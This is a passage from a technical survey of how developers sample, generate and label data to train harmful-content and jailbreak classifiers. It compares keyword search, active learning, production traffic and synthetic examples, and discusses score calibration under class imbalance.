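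The researchers compiled 89 hate words in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, along with the names of 12 communities that are often targeted. They took up to four tweets containing each pairing of a community name and a hate word, and up to 50 tweets for each of five slurs that contain a community's name. They also took 50 random tweets mentioning each community, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the name itself as hateful. The fixed quotas in this stratified sampling stop a few common words from filling the whole sample.

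About a third of the resulting 1,607 tweets were hateful, compared with 0.16% of a separate random sample of 30,000 tweets. The search made hateful tweets about 200 times as common, so finding each one required labeling about three tweets instead of roughly 600.

Of the 49 hateful tweets in the random sample, 93.8% contained none of the seed keywords, so even a team that read every tweet matching the list would have missed nearly all of the hateful tweets. In the keyword sample, only 7.5% of hateful tweets lacked a seed keyword, and those probably came from the tweets chosen for mentioning a community.

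A search can also yield a high share of harmful examples because many of them come from the same source. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) lists four earlier datasets built by keyword search, in which between 5.8% and 31% of tweets were hateful. In the dataset with 31%, one user had written 96% of the racist tweets and another 44% of the sexist ones.

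Choosing better search terms is difficult. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be useful, and articles that use the clearer term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives. Someone who searched only for "birth control" could not tell this from the results.

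### User reports and similar texts

Platforms also have texts that users have reported. These require no searching, but reports depend on somebody objecting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where many harms go under-reported, some users don't report content they went looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to track. Across Pinterest's policies, the prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Reports are probably even less useful for chatbot prompts, since the only person who sees a harmful request is usually the one who wrote it.

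Confirmed cases can help researchers find others like them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses this approach on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. To look for harm that the platform's moderators had missed, the researchers chose the 1,000 unmoderated posts closest in meaning to moderated ones. This method can find harmful posts that share no keywords with the known cases, but it will miss harmful posts unlike anything moderators have acted on.

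### Sampling by a classifier's score

Once a developer has even a weak classifier, the simplest way to search with it is to label the texts that score above a threshold. The share of these texts that are harmful is the classifier's precision at that threshold. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier in the earlier worked example has a precision of 8%, so labellers review about 12 texts to find each harmful example, instead of 1,000. They never see the 10% of harmful texts that the classifier misses.

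Uncertainty sampling, the standard form of active learning, selects the texts that score closest to 0.5. The reasoning is that a classifier learns little from labels that confirm its confident predictions and most from labels on borderline texts. When harm is rare, though, texts with middling scores are often safe, so people may label many of them and still find few harmful examples.

Rahman and colleagues compared the two approaches on 4,725 labelled tweets, starting from five hateful and five non-hateful ones. Always picking the highest-scoring tweet found more hateful tweets than picking the most uncertain one and led to better classification, especially when few tweets could be labelled. Early classifiers make enough mistakes that their highest-scoring texts also include many borderline cases. After people had labelled half the tweets, active learning had found about 80% of the hateful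 ones.

Labelling a random half of the tweets would have found 50% of the hateful ones, so the gain is smaller than it sounds. The 4,725 tweets also came from an earlier search and were 14% hateful, so the experiment provides little evidence about traffic that is 0.1% hateful. The researchers expect active learning to do better with a larger pool to choose from.

That earlier search used pooling, a method from information retrieval, the study of search engines. Relevant documents are rare in a large collection, as harmful texts are in traffic, so researchers build a test collection by running many different search systems and having people judge only the documents those systems rank highly. Rahman and colleagues applied pooling to hate speech by training five kinds of model on each of five existing datasets. They scored a large random sample of tweets with all the resulting classifiers, kept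 every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold, and drew at random from those. Taking only the top-ranked tweets had produced less variety.

Pooling produced a sample that was 14.1% hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a public list of hate words, the sample had 14.6 hateful tweets that contained none. The figure was 10.4 for a dataset that combined keyword and random sampling, and would be zero by definition for a dataset restricted to the list. The measure is crude because the list is so broad that 64% of the non-hateful tweets in the test set also contained a word from it. At least four of the five datasets used to train the classifiers were collected through keyword searches, so pooling probably missed some of the kinds of hate speech that those searches missed.

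### How the methods compared on Nigerian tweets

Tonneau and colleagues used a variant called certainty sampling, which draws from the texts that the classifier scores highest. They trained a first model on the keyword sample, ranked all 100 million tweets by its score, and drew 20 tweets from each of five bands of the ranking: the top 1,000, ranks 1,000 to 10,000, and so on down to rank 10 million. People labelled these 100 tweets, the team retrained the model with them, and the cycle repeated 25 times.

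Much of the method's reach comes from labeling tweets in the lower bands, where the team could find hate that the model had ranked too low. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the pool held about 160,000 hateful tweets. Even a perfect ranking would have run out of them early in the fourth band, so about two fifths of the labeled tweets should have been mostly safe. For testing, the team also pooled 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten models.

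| Sample | Tweets with a majority label | Hateful | Labels per hateful tweet | Hateful tweets with no seed keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 1,607 | 33% | 3 | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 2,405 | 25% | 4 | 72.5% |
| Pooled high scores | 1,965 | 50% | 2 | 70.8% |
| Random | 29,999 | 0.16% | 612 | 93.8% |

Active learning required one more label per hateful tweet than keyword sampling, but it found a kind of hateful tweet that the keyword sample almost entirely missed. The two samples differed less on other measures of variety. Distinct words made up 33.3% of the words in the hateful tweets found by active learning and 32.2% in the keyword sample. The average distance in meaning between hateful tweets was 0.152 with active learning, 0.139 in the keyword sample and 0.172 in the random sample.

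The variety helped. The team cut both training sets to the same size and class ratio, trained several models on each, and measured average precision on the random sample. The active learning set consistently produced higher scores, with particularly large gains for models that had not previously trained on African languages. Scores on random tweets remained low overall, at 34% for the best model trained on both sets together.

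Tonneau and colleagues credit the diversity of the training data. The safe tweets may also have mattered, since many that active learning chose were hard negatives, safe texts that the model had scored as hateful. Matching the size and class ratio does not separate these explanations. Active learning also depended on the keyword sample for its first model, so the comparison supports starting with keywords and then switching to active learning, rather than skipping keywords.

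### OpenAI's 2022 pipeline

Markov and colleagues combined several of these methods in a production system. They first drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information, and scored the texts with their latest moderation model. Three selection streams then ran in parallel on the same pool:

- a random stream, which kept part of the labelled data in line with real traffic
- a high-score stream, which drew at random from texts above a threshold in each category
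- an uncertainty stream, which took texts with a category score closest to 0.5

The team merged the three streams and reweighted the result using metadata attached to the texts, with weights proportional to the square root of the number of samples. In a hypothetical case where the metadata identified customers, one customer might have sent 10,000 of the selected texts and another 100. Sampling in proportion to those counts would favour the larger customer by 100 to 1. Using square roots reduces the ratio to 10 to 1, so the larger customer still contributes more without crowding out everyone else. The team also changed the mix of streams over time, depending on which categories most needed work.

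To test the approach, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they trained a model, scored 500,000 production texts, chose about 2,000 to label, and added them to the training set. They then repeated the procedure with random selection. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The table below gives the shares by category, and its last two columns give the number of labels needed to find 100 examples of each.

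| Category | Share at random | Share with active learning | Labels for 100, random | Labels for 100, active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 6,700 | 390 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 18,000 | 1,600 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 40,000 | 2,300 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 42,000 | 4,100 |
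| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 59,000 | 3,200 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 111,000 | 5,400 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 333,000 | 15,000 |

The gain is at least tenfold in every category, but the figures for the rarest ones are rough. Three rounds produced about 6,000 randomly chosen texts, and 0.03% of 6,000 is only about two texts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.12%. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers put threatening hate at 0.017% of sampled prompts. At that rate, finding 100 examples by random sampling would take about 590,000 labels.

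Classifiers trained on examples chosen by active learning improved more in all eight categories than those trained on randomly chosen ones. The experiment compares the whole mixture of streams with random sampling, so it doesn't show which stream produced the gains. The higher yield also exposed labellers to undesired text about 12 times as often as random sampling would.

A search can find only the examples that are in the pool. At a rate of 0.03%, each pool of 500,000 texts held about 150 examples of threatening hate, and the 2,000 texts picked from it included about 13 of them. Even a perfect search would have to score more than three million texts to collect 1,000 examples. Scoring a text takes much less work than labelling it, so a larger pool is often worth having. Some subcategories still had hardly any examples after several rounds, so the team used a language model to generate more.

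### What Google has disclosed since

Google has since described several systems for checking advertisements, where harmful examples are also scarce. They differ from OpenAI's 2022 pipeline mainly in using large language models for the first pass.

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, give a language model only a written description of the target, such as clickbait, and have it label a large set of ads, fewer than 1% of which are really clickbait. Software then clusters the ads labelled clickbait and those labelled benign separately, and finds where clusters with different labels overlap. From each overlap, it sends experts the pairs of ads that are most alike but have opposite labels. This is partly uncertainty sampling, since the pairs lie where the model is most easily confused, but drawing them from many different overlaps also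 adds variety.

After five or six rounds, the experts had labelled a few hundred ads, about 40% of them positive. The comparison set had about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, about 5% of them positive. The team measured each model's agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, switching from the crowd labels to the expert labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters barely improved.

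The small set also had much more accurate labels, since the crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41, so the whole gain can't be credited to better selection. Having experts label randomly chosen ads would have separated the two effects, but a random sample that small would have contained only a handful of positives.

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes another Google system, which filters ads, removes duplicates, groups similar ones, and has a language model review one ad from each group. The decision then applies to the rest of the group. The same method would suit chatbot traffic, where hundreds of users may paste the same jailbreak, but a wrong decision could mislabel the whole group.

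Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, look for ads that are offensive when paired with a particular search. They sample both ads that users saw and ads that existing filters had rejected, because training only on ads that users saw would leave out the offensive ads that the filters already catch. A chatbot developer likewise has to decide whether to sample blocked messages. Starting from ads that people had labelled offensive, the team linked ads with similar images or landing pages and spread the offensive label along the links. People labelled several thousand of the borderline cases found this way, and a large model trained on human labels then labelled millions more to train a smaller model. The finished system cut offensive pairings by more than 80% in a live test, although that figure reflects the new models as well as the search for examples.

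### The feedback problem

A search guided by a classifier tends to find more of what the classifier already detects. Suppose a classifier trained on examples of hate against Muslims gives a hateful comment about Hindus a score of 0.02. High-score sampling skips the comment, and so does uncertainty sampling, because 0.02 is far from 0.5. Nobody labels it, so the next version of the classifier will probably give it a similar score. Meanwhile, the labelled set fills with hate against Muslims, and any test drawn from that set shows steady improvement.

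Silcock and Löwe ran almost exactly this experiment on 39,565 social media comments. Hate against religious groups made up 1.34% of the training comments. The starting set contained 50 hateful comments about Muslims, none about any other religious group, and 50 comments from outside the target class. Each method then chose 1,000 more comments over ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 25 times.

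| Method | Target comments among the 1,000 chosen | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | About 10 | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 69 | 10% | 2% |
| Discriminative active learning | 101 | 53% | 55% |

Uncertainty sampling found about seven times as many hateful comments as random sampling but produced a much worse classifier. Hate against groups missing from the starting set made up 64% of the hateful comments available and only 39% of those that uncertainty sampling found. That skew is consistent with the feedback problem, but it doesn't explain why recall also fell for hate against Muslims, which the starting set covered. Perhaps a small model had trouble learning from a training set made up largely of borderline comments.

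Discriminative active learning ignores the harm score and instead trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones. It then picks the texts least like those already labelled. Of the hateful comments it found, 93% were about groups missing from the starting set. Core-set selection also favours texts far from the labelled ones, but its recall on the missing groups was only 16%, so looking for unfamiliar texts isn't enough in itself. Precision stayed below 20% for every method, and none of these classifiers was close to usable.

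The problem doesn't always appear. When the researchers left sports out of the starting set in a similar test on news articles, every active-learning method recovered 86% to 91% of sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. News topics are easy to tell apart, so a few sports articles were enough for the classifier to find most of the others. Harmful requests to chatbots take many indirect forms and are probably closer to the hate-speech case. The hate-speech experiment exaggerates the bias, since a real keyword search would rarely return hate against only one group. Its test set also had only 63 hateful comments about the other groups.

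A simpler remedy is to select texts of different kinds. In *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) cluster the pool and then take the most uncertain texts from each cluster. They applied this to about 11,000 Reddit posts on topics such as self-harm, legal trouble and emergencies, and used a language model to add five variations of each selected post. Emergencies, the rarest category, made up 30 of 600 training texts with clustering, 24 with ordinary uncertainty sampling, 12 with random sampling, and none with core-set selection. Since each post became six texts, the first three figures correspond to roughly five, four and two real posts. The method makes sense, but these counts are too small to rank it above the others.

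### Why developers keep a random stream

Random sampling gives every text the same chance of selection, regardless of how the classifier scores it, so it can find harm that every other method misses. It also supplies the ordinary safe text that makes up most of a classifier's input in use, and it allows an unbiased estimate of how prevalent harm is.

Random sampling is a weak safeguard against missing rare kinds of harm. The chance that n random texts include no example of a harm with prevalence p is (1−p)^n, so a 95% chance of at least one example requires about 3/p texts. A kind of harm that makes up 1% of traffic will probably show up within 300 labels, but one that makes up 0.03% requires 10,000 labels for the same chance. If OpenAI had picked a third of its 2,000 texts per round at random, it would have needed about 15 rounds to label that many random texts.

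Pinterest uses a compromise between random and targeted sampling. Dobi and colleagues give each item a weight equal to its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. This makes high-risk items much more likely to be sampled, but the constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Items too new to have a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. When estimating prevalence, the team divides by each item's chance of selection, which serves the same purpose as the weights in a stratified sample.

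This corrects the bias, but in the team's simulations, relying too heavily on the risk score made the estimates much less reliable. Knowing each text's chance of selection is still valuable. Silcock and Löwe point out that the statistical methods that correct for a classifier's errors need every text to have a known, positive chance of selection, and that a keyword search gives most texts no chance.

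Cheaper labels would make random sampling more practical. Pinterest now uses a language model to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But for threatening hate, at a prevalence of 0.03%, nearly four in five flagged texts would be false positives even if the model had 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.1%. People would have to check every flagged text, and they still wouldn't see any harmful text the model missed.

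## Building training sets from public, written and generated examples

Developers can search for harmful examples only if they have user traffic. A company that hasn't launched its chatbot has none, few academic groups can get any, and even a busy service may find almost nothing in a narrow category. Developers who lack examples reuse published datasets, pay people to write harmful prompts, or have a language model generate them. Developers of open guard models usually combine these sources.

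### Public and written examples

Published datasets are the cheapest source, but each follows its own policy, so their labels often conflict. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) merges many public datasets into a training set of about 200,000 examples and converts every label to a common scheme. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, which describes a guard model for the games platform Roblox, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) instead kept each dataset's own labels and categories and treated every category as a separate task. This preserves what the labellers meant, but the model has to learn several policies at once.

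The three public datasets used for the Roblox model, BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, also overlap. All three take prompts from large collections of conversations published by Anthropic, many of them with people trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. Combining the datasets therefore adds less variety than their sizes suggest.

People who try to provoke a model don't always write something harmful. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label 3,099 prompts from one of Anthropic's collections, and it marked 1,102 as benign. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) counts all 160,583 prompts in its copy of Anthropic's red-team data as harmful and trains on 13,000 of them. If those prompts are at all similar to the ones labelled in *WildGuard*, many of the 13,000 are benign.

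### Generated examples

Language models can supply examples that are hard to collect any other way. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) uses generated data for kinds of harm that are scarce, legally restricted, or unsafe for people to write about. In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found almost no public data on self-harm or graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the examples for their first classifier.

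The prompts were templates with random details filled in. One asked for a forum post about self-harm, written by a teenager's friend, set last week and containing some spelling errors. It also required the unrelated word "camera" and banned the phrase "self-harm" to add variety.

Rao and colleagues used a longer process for WildGuardMix:

1. They divided harm into 13 subcategories and listed narrow topics within each, such as body shaming.
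2. They gave GPT-4 a topic and a definition and asked for three realistic requests that a chatbot should refuse.
3. Software removed requests that shared too many three-word sequences with others.
4. A separate system rewrote many of the requests as jailbreaks, using tactics it had extracted from real conversations.

GPT-4 also wrote safe requests that look harmful, so that the classifier would not learn to flag alarming words by themselves.

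The generator may refuse to write harmful text, and an unnoticed refusal becomes a bad training example. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model trained mostly on generated prompts, reports that a refusal in Swahili passed an English keyword filter and entered the data as a harmless prompt. The developers now compare the meaning of each translated text with a bank of typical refusals. Generated prompts also tend to be too long and too tidy. HaloGuard's generator usually wrote prompts about one length band longer than requested, so the developers asked for shorter prompts than they wanted.

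### What the training sets contain

Aegis 2.0 relies more on human labelling than most of these sets. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 annotators labelled 29,048 prompts and conversations, with at least three labels for each. The table compares the main sets with ToxicChat's random sample of real messages.

| Dataset | Size | Main source of prompts | Share harmful | Multiple of ToxicChat's share | Who or what labelled |
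|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 1,259,451 | Generated from written rules | 35.0% | 4.9 | The generator's instructions, with automated checks |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 (Nandwana and colleagues) | 384,233 | Three public sets (55%); generated (45%) | 55.5% | 7.8 | People and language models |
| BeaverTails, as used by Roblox | 99,481 | Mainly Anthropic's collections | 55.1% | 7.8 | People |
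| WildGuardMix, training part (Rao and colleagues) | 86,759 | Generated (87%) | 51.1% of standalone prompts | 7.2 | Mainly GPT-4 |
| Aegis 2.0 (Ghosh and colleagues) | 34,248 | Anthropic's collections and public sets of attacks | 51.7% of human-labelled items | 7.3 | People; language models for some responses |
| *Reflex-Guard*, training part | 26,000 | Anthropic's collections; AlpacaEval for safe prompts | 50.0% | 7.0 | The source of each prompt |
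| ToxicChat (Lin and colleagues) | 10,166 | Real users | 7.1% | 1 | People, after an automatic filter |

The multiples are rough. In BeaverTails and most of the Roblox set, each label covers a prompt together with a chatbot's response, and a harmful prompt can get a harmless response. In WildGuardMix, about half of the standalone prompts are harmful, but only 22% of the responses are. ToxicChat's 7.1% covers every kind of toxic content. For a single category with a prevalence of 0.1%, the same training shares would be 350 to 555 times too high.

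Developers mostly justify these ratios by coverage and balance. Rao and colleagues balanced harmful and benign prompts, direct requests and jailbreaks, and refusals and compliant answers, so that one model could learn to judge prompts, responses and refusals. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a balance of safe and unsafe responses and a dataset companies could use commercially, which ruled out text generated by GPT-4. *GRAID* (2025) adds 1,200 generated examples to its training sets while keeping the categories balanced. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers specialist fields, samples real users' prompts from public collections so that harmful and benign ones are both well represented.

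*Reflex-Guard* gives a weaker reason for balancing its data. It discards 92% of its harmful prompts to avoid misleading accuracy figures, but reporting precision and recall would solve that problem without discarding anything.

The high share of harmful examples in the Roblox set, 55.5%, seems to be partly a side effect of how the team generated responses. Nandwana and colleagues gave a language model their policy document and had it write attack prompts, then collected responses from three other models. The share labelled harmful was 45% for responses from a Llama model, 74% for Mistral and 77% for a version of Qwen altered to stop refusing. If the prompts were similar, the harmful share depended largely on how often each model refused. Nandwana and colleagues argue for the set's size and breadth but do not explain its high harmful share.

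*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a classifier trained on plenty of harmful text and too little ordinary text will do well on tests of harmful prompts but flag too many safe prompts once deployed. Its developers therefore made 17% of the training set everyday requests on subjects such as programming and health. Another 48% are safe prompts close to a harmful topic, such as a question about how investigators detect arson.

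The safe examples are also unusual, since nearly all safe messages in real traffic are ordinary. In WildGuardMix, about 61% of the safe standalone prompts are either requests that sound alarming or safe requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Only about 29% come from real users or are ordinary requests for help. In HaloGuard's data, 74% of the safe prompts are close to a harmful topic. These examples teach a classifier difficult distinctions, but even if a developer matched the harmful share to real traffic, the safe messages would still be very unrealistic.

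### What the substitutes were worth on real messages

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most direct comparison of public, generated and production data. They first trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 curated synthetic ones, and finally added 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic. They tested every version on production texts and repeated the training three times. The table gives average precision.

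| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus synthetic and production | Public data plus unlabelled production text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.730 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 0.491 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 | 0.369 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.281 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 | 0.759 |
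| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 | 0.643 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.453 |

Production data helped in every category, and it improved the self-harm classifier from nearly useless to reasonable. The researchers attribute the poor results with public data to differences in policy and style. OpenAI's traffic in 2022 consisted of long texts, often with several worked examples for the model to imitate, while public datasets mostly held short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia.

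The self-harm figures are a poor test of synthetic data, though. The paper presents the 69,000 synthetic examples mainly as a fix for hate scores, because an earlier model had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. Many of the examples came from templates that put either a group of people or an object into the same insulting sentence, and a classifier could hardly learn much about self-harm from those. In the hate category, the synthetic examples raised average precision from 0.417 to 0.551.

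The scores for rare categories may also be imprecise. The production test set had about 5,500 texts, and at the rate OpenAI found in random samples, only about five would involve self-harm. Unless the team enriched the test set, a few texts could have changed the self-harm score a lot. The gain from production data is more convincing because it appears in all eight categories, including common ones such as sexual content.

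**Unlabelled traffic also helped.** The last column of the table shows results for domain adversarial training, which used 100,000 unlabelled production texts. During training, one part of the network estimates how much the model's internal representations of public and production texts differ, and the rest learns to reduce that difference while still separating harmful from safe texts. The classifier therefore relies less on features found only in public datasets. With public labels alone, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, far more than the synthetic examples did. Once the team had labelled production data, the method added little and slightly hurt some categories, so it is most useful to a developer who has traffic but hasn't yet labelled it.

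OpenAI's results with larger synthetic sets depended on how the examples were labelled. For subcategories that stayed rare after several rounds of searching, the team showed GPT-3 some real harmful examples, had it write more, and had people label the results. This gave a clear improvement. In another experiment, the team generated twice as many examples as its whole labelled dataset contained and labelled them by their prompts, so any text generated from a request for undesired text counted as undesired. Adding this set made the classifier worse.

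Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels confused the model. They note that earlier studies in which noisy synthetic data helped had started with only a handful of labelled examples, whereas OpenAI already had a large, accurate set. A developer with no data may therefore benefit from examples that would harm a mature system. The two experiments also differed in size, so they don't prove that human labelling caused the different results, though that is the most likely explanation.

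**ToxicChat gives a similar result for chatbot prompts.** Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model on ToxicChat and on six older toxicity datasets, then tested each version on held-out ToxicChat messages. The model trained on ToxicChat reached an F1 of 72.1%. The best of the others reached 51.6% and was trained on ConvAbuse, which records people abusing conversational systems and so is the closest of the six to chatbot traffic. Adding the other five datasets to ConvAbuse lowered F1 to 42.7%.

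The combined model did especially badly on jailbreaks, catching 5.1% of them, compared with 83.5% for the model trained on ToxicChat. People on social media write insults directly, but a chatbot user may ask politely for one or wrap the request in a long story. The ToxicChat model also had an advantage because the same researchers labelled its training and test messages, so some of its lead must come from learning their definition of toxicity.

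### Where generated examples have worked

The best-known success is Anthropic's first system of constitutional classifiers, which preceded the two-step system described earlier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to block jailbreaks that seek help with weapons such as chemical ones. They began with a constitution, a set of written rules for what the classifier should block and allow. For example, it lists buying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

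A language model trained to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse, wrote requests covering both lists and then answered them. Another model filtered out any remaining refusals. The team expanded the data by translating and paraphrasing the texts and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. Finally, it added a large pool of harmless text from outside contractors, not from users of Anthropic's chatbot.

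The system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out for testing with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The rules describing harmless content were important for keeping that increase small. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for examples to turn up in traffic.

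The 95% figure comes from attacks made for the test and the 0.38-point figure from ordinary use, and neither measures how many real attempts the classifiers would catch. Even though refusals rose only slightly, most of the new ones could be wrong. If one message in 10,000 sought help with chemical weapons, at most one in 38 of the extra refusals could be correct. Anthropic may still accept these mistaken refusals, given how much harm a single successful attempt could do.

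Anthropic's approach differed in several ways from OpenAI's earlier, failed experiment with noisy synthetic data. Anthropic had a much more capable generator and covered a narrower subject. Its rules described both safe and harmful content, and its developers mixed in harmless text from people. It was also trying to catch requests so rare and dangerous that it could not rely on finding examples in traffic, whereas OpenAI's synthetic set had to improve on a large collection of good labels. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

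**Generated data is most valuable when no public dataset covers the policy.** Roblox restricts things that most chatbots allow, such as profanity, asking for donations and directing users to other platforms. Nandwana and colleagues tested their model on attacks written by people and labelled by policy experts under these rules. Removing the generated examples from training cut F1 from 79.6% to 20.3% on this test, but only from 79.1% to 74.8% on ToxicChat.

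Language models labeled the generated Roblox data, and the team calibrated these models and compared them with GPT-4o. Judged against human experts, GPT-4o caught 90% of violations but flagged 9.3% of acceptable items. The gain on Roblox's own policy evidently outweighed such errors, helped by the use of the same categories in the policy document, the generated examples and the test.

*HaloGuard 1.0* extends generation from rules to 2,940 narrow topics in 46 languages. For each harmful topic, the developers generated closely matched safe prompts as well as harmful ones. The smaller of its two models, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% across seven public benchmarks, better than open guard models more than 30 times its size. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. If 1% of prompts were harmful, those rates would give a precision of about 18%,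 although the safe prompts in benchmarks are often harder to classify than ordinary messages.

HaloGuard's generator had many real messages to imitate, so this success does not show that generated data can replace them. The developers collected prompts from public sources, including about 5,000 from ToxicChat's training half and 5,600 from WildChat, and had the generator copy their length, tone and vocabulary. They did this because generated prompts otherwise don't look like real traffic, and a classifier can learn the generator's style instead of the policy. ToxicChat's test half is one of the seven benchmarks, so the model had some exposure to ToxicChat's style before the test.

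The style of training examples can matter even within a single language. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data consisted mostly of statements, while the harmful prompts it needed to catch were commands such as "write how to". The developers generated 812 short commands about crime, sex and self-harm to fill the gap. A set that small takes little work to make and check, but someone first has to examine realistic prompts to find out what is missing.

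Rao and colleagues measured how much a few real messages can add to a large generated set. WildGuardMix includes 1,888 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which make up 2.2% of its training data. Half of them are harmful according to OpenAI's moderation model. Training without them lowered F1 on ToxicChat from 70.8% to about 60.5%. Some of that loss may be specific to ToxicChat, since LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the same website as ToxicChat and may contain similar messages.

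Removing the real messages from the training data lowered the prompt score only slightly, from 88.9% to 88.7%, on WildGuardMix's test set of generated prompts labelled by people. A developer who tested only on generated prompts would have concluded that the real messages added little.

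## What changing the ratio of harmful to safe examples does to a classifier

A classifier trained on a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic contains tends to give real traffic scores that are too high. Developers can calculate this error and correct for it if only the ratio of harmful to safe texts differs, but they have to measure it if the texts within each class also differ.

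### How the ratio enters the scores

A classifier's score estimates the probability that a text is harmful, assuming the text comes from the same mix as the training set. That probability depends on the text's wording and on how common harmful texts are in the set. Bayes' rule separates these two factors most simply when the probability is written as odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.

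Write q for the harmful share in training. Write L for the likelihood ratio, which is how often such a text occurs among harmful texts divided by how often it occurs among safe ones. For a well-fitted classifier,

model odds = L × q/(1−q)

In traffic with prevalence p, the odds for the same text are

true odds = L × p/(1−p)

Dividing the second line by the first removes L:

true odds = model odds × [p/(1−p)] / [q/(1−q)]

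Suppose half the training examples are harmful, but only 1% of traffic is. The odds of harm are then 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 99 in traffic. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data, which become 9 to 99 in traffic, or a probability of about 8%. A text in traffic has an even chance of being harmful at a score of 0.99, which means odds of 99 to 1 in the training data. The table gives the true probability of harm in traffic for several scores.

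| Score | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 88% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction multiplies every text's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how the texts rank or the average precision on a given test set. An operator who picks the threshold using real traffic will also make the same decisions with or without the correction. It helps people who leave the threshold at 0.5 or read a score of 0.9 as near certainty.

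In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved the rule for true probabilities, so it holds however a classifier estimates them. That year, the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng recommended an equivalent correction for research on wars and other rare events. It let researchers collect data on every war but only a sample of peaceful cases.

At a fixed threshold, the training ratio also affects how heavily a classifier weighs missed harmful messages against false flags. A moderator who thinks a missed harmful message is nine times as bad as a false flag should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. In traffic with 1% prevalence, this corresponds to a score of about 0.92 from the classifier above. Leaving its threshold at 0.5 flags everything with more than a 1% chance, which makes sense only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag.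 Elkan shows how to use this effect deliberately, by multiplying the number of safe training examples by t/(1−t) so that software with a fixed threshold of 0.5 behaves as if its threshold were t.

### Why enriched samples break the correction

The derivation assumes that L is the same in training and in traffic, so that harmful texts in training resemble those in traffic, and likewise for safe texts. When only the shares of harmful and safe texts differ, the change is called prior shift. A developer who labels a random sample and then drops most of the safe texts at random creates prior shift, but few training sets are built this way.

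Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes samples whose texts are selected by chance, by label, by content, or by both label and content. The prior-shift correction applies only to selection by label. Keyword and score-based searches select by content, because nobody knows the labels until people have read the texts. A text with a given wording is then as likely to be harmful in the sample as in traffic, so the scores may need no correction.

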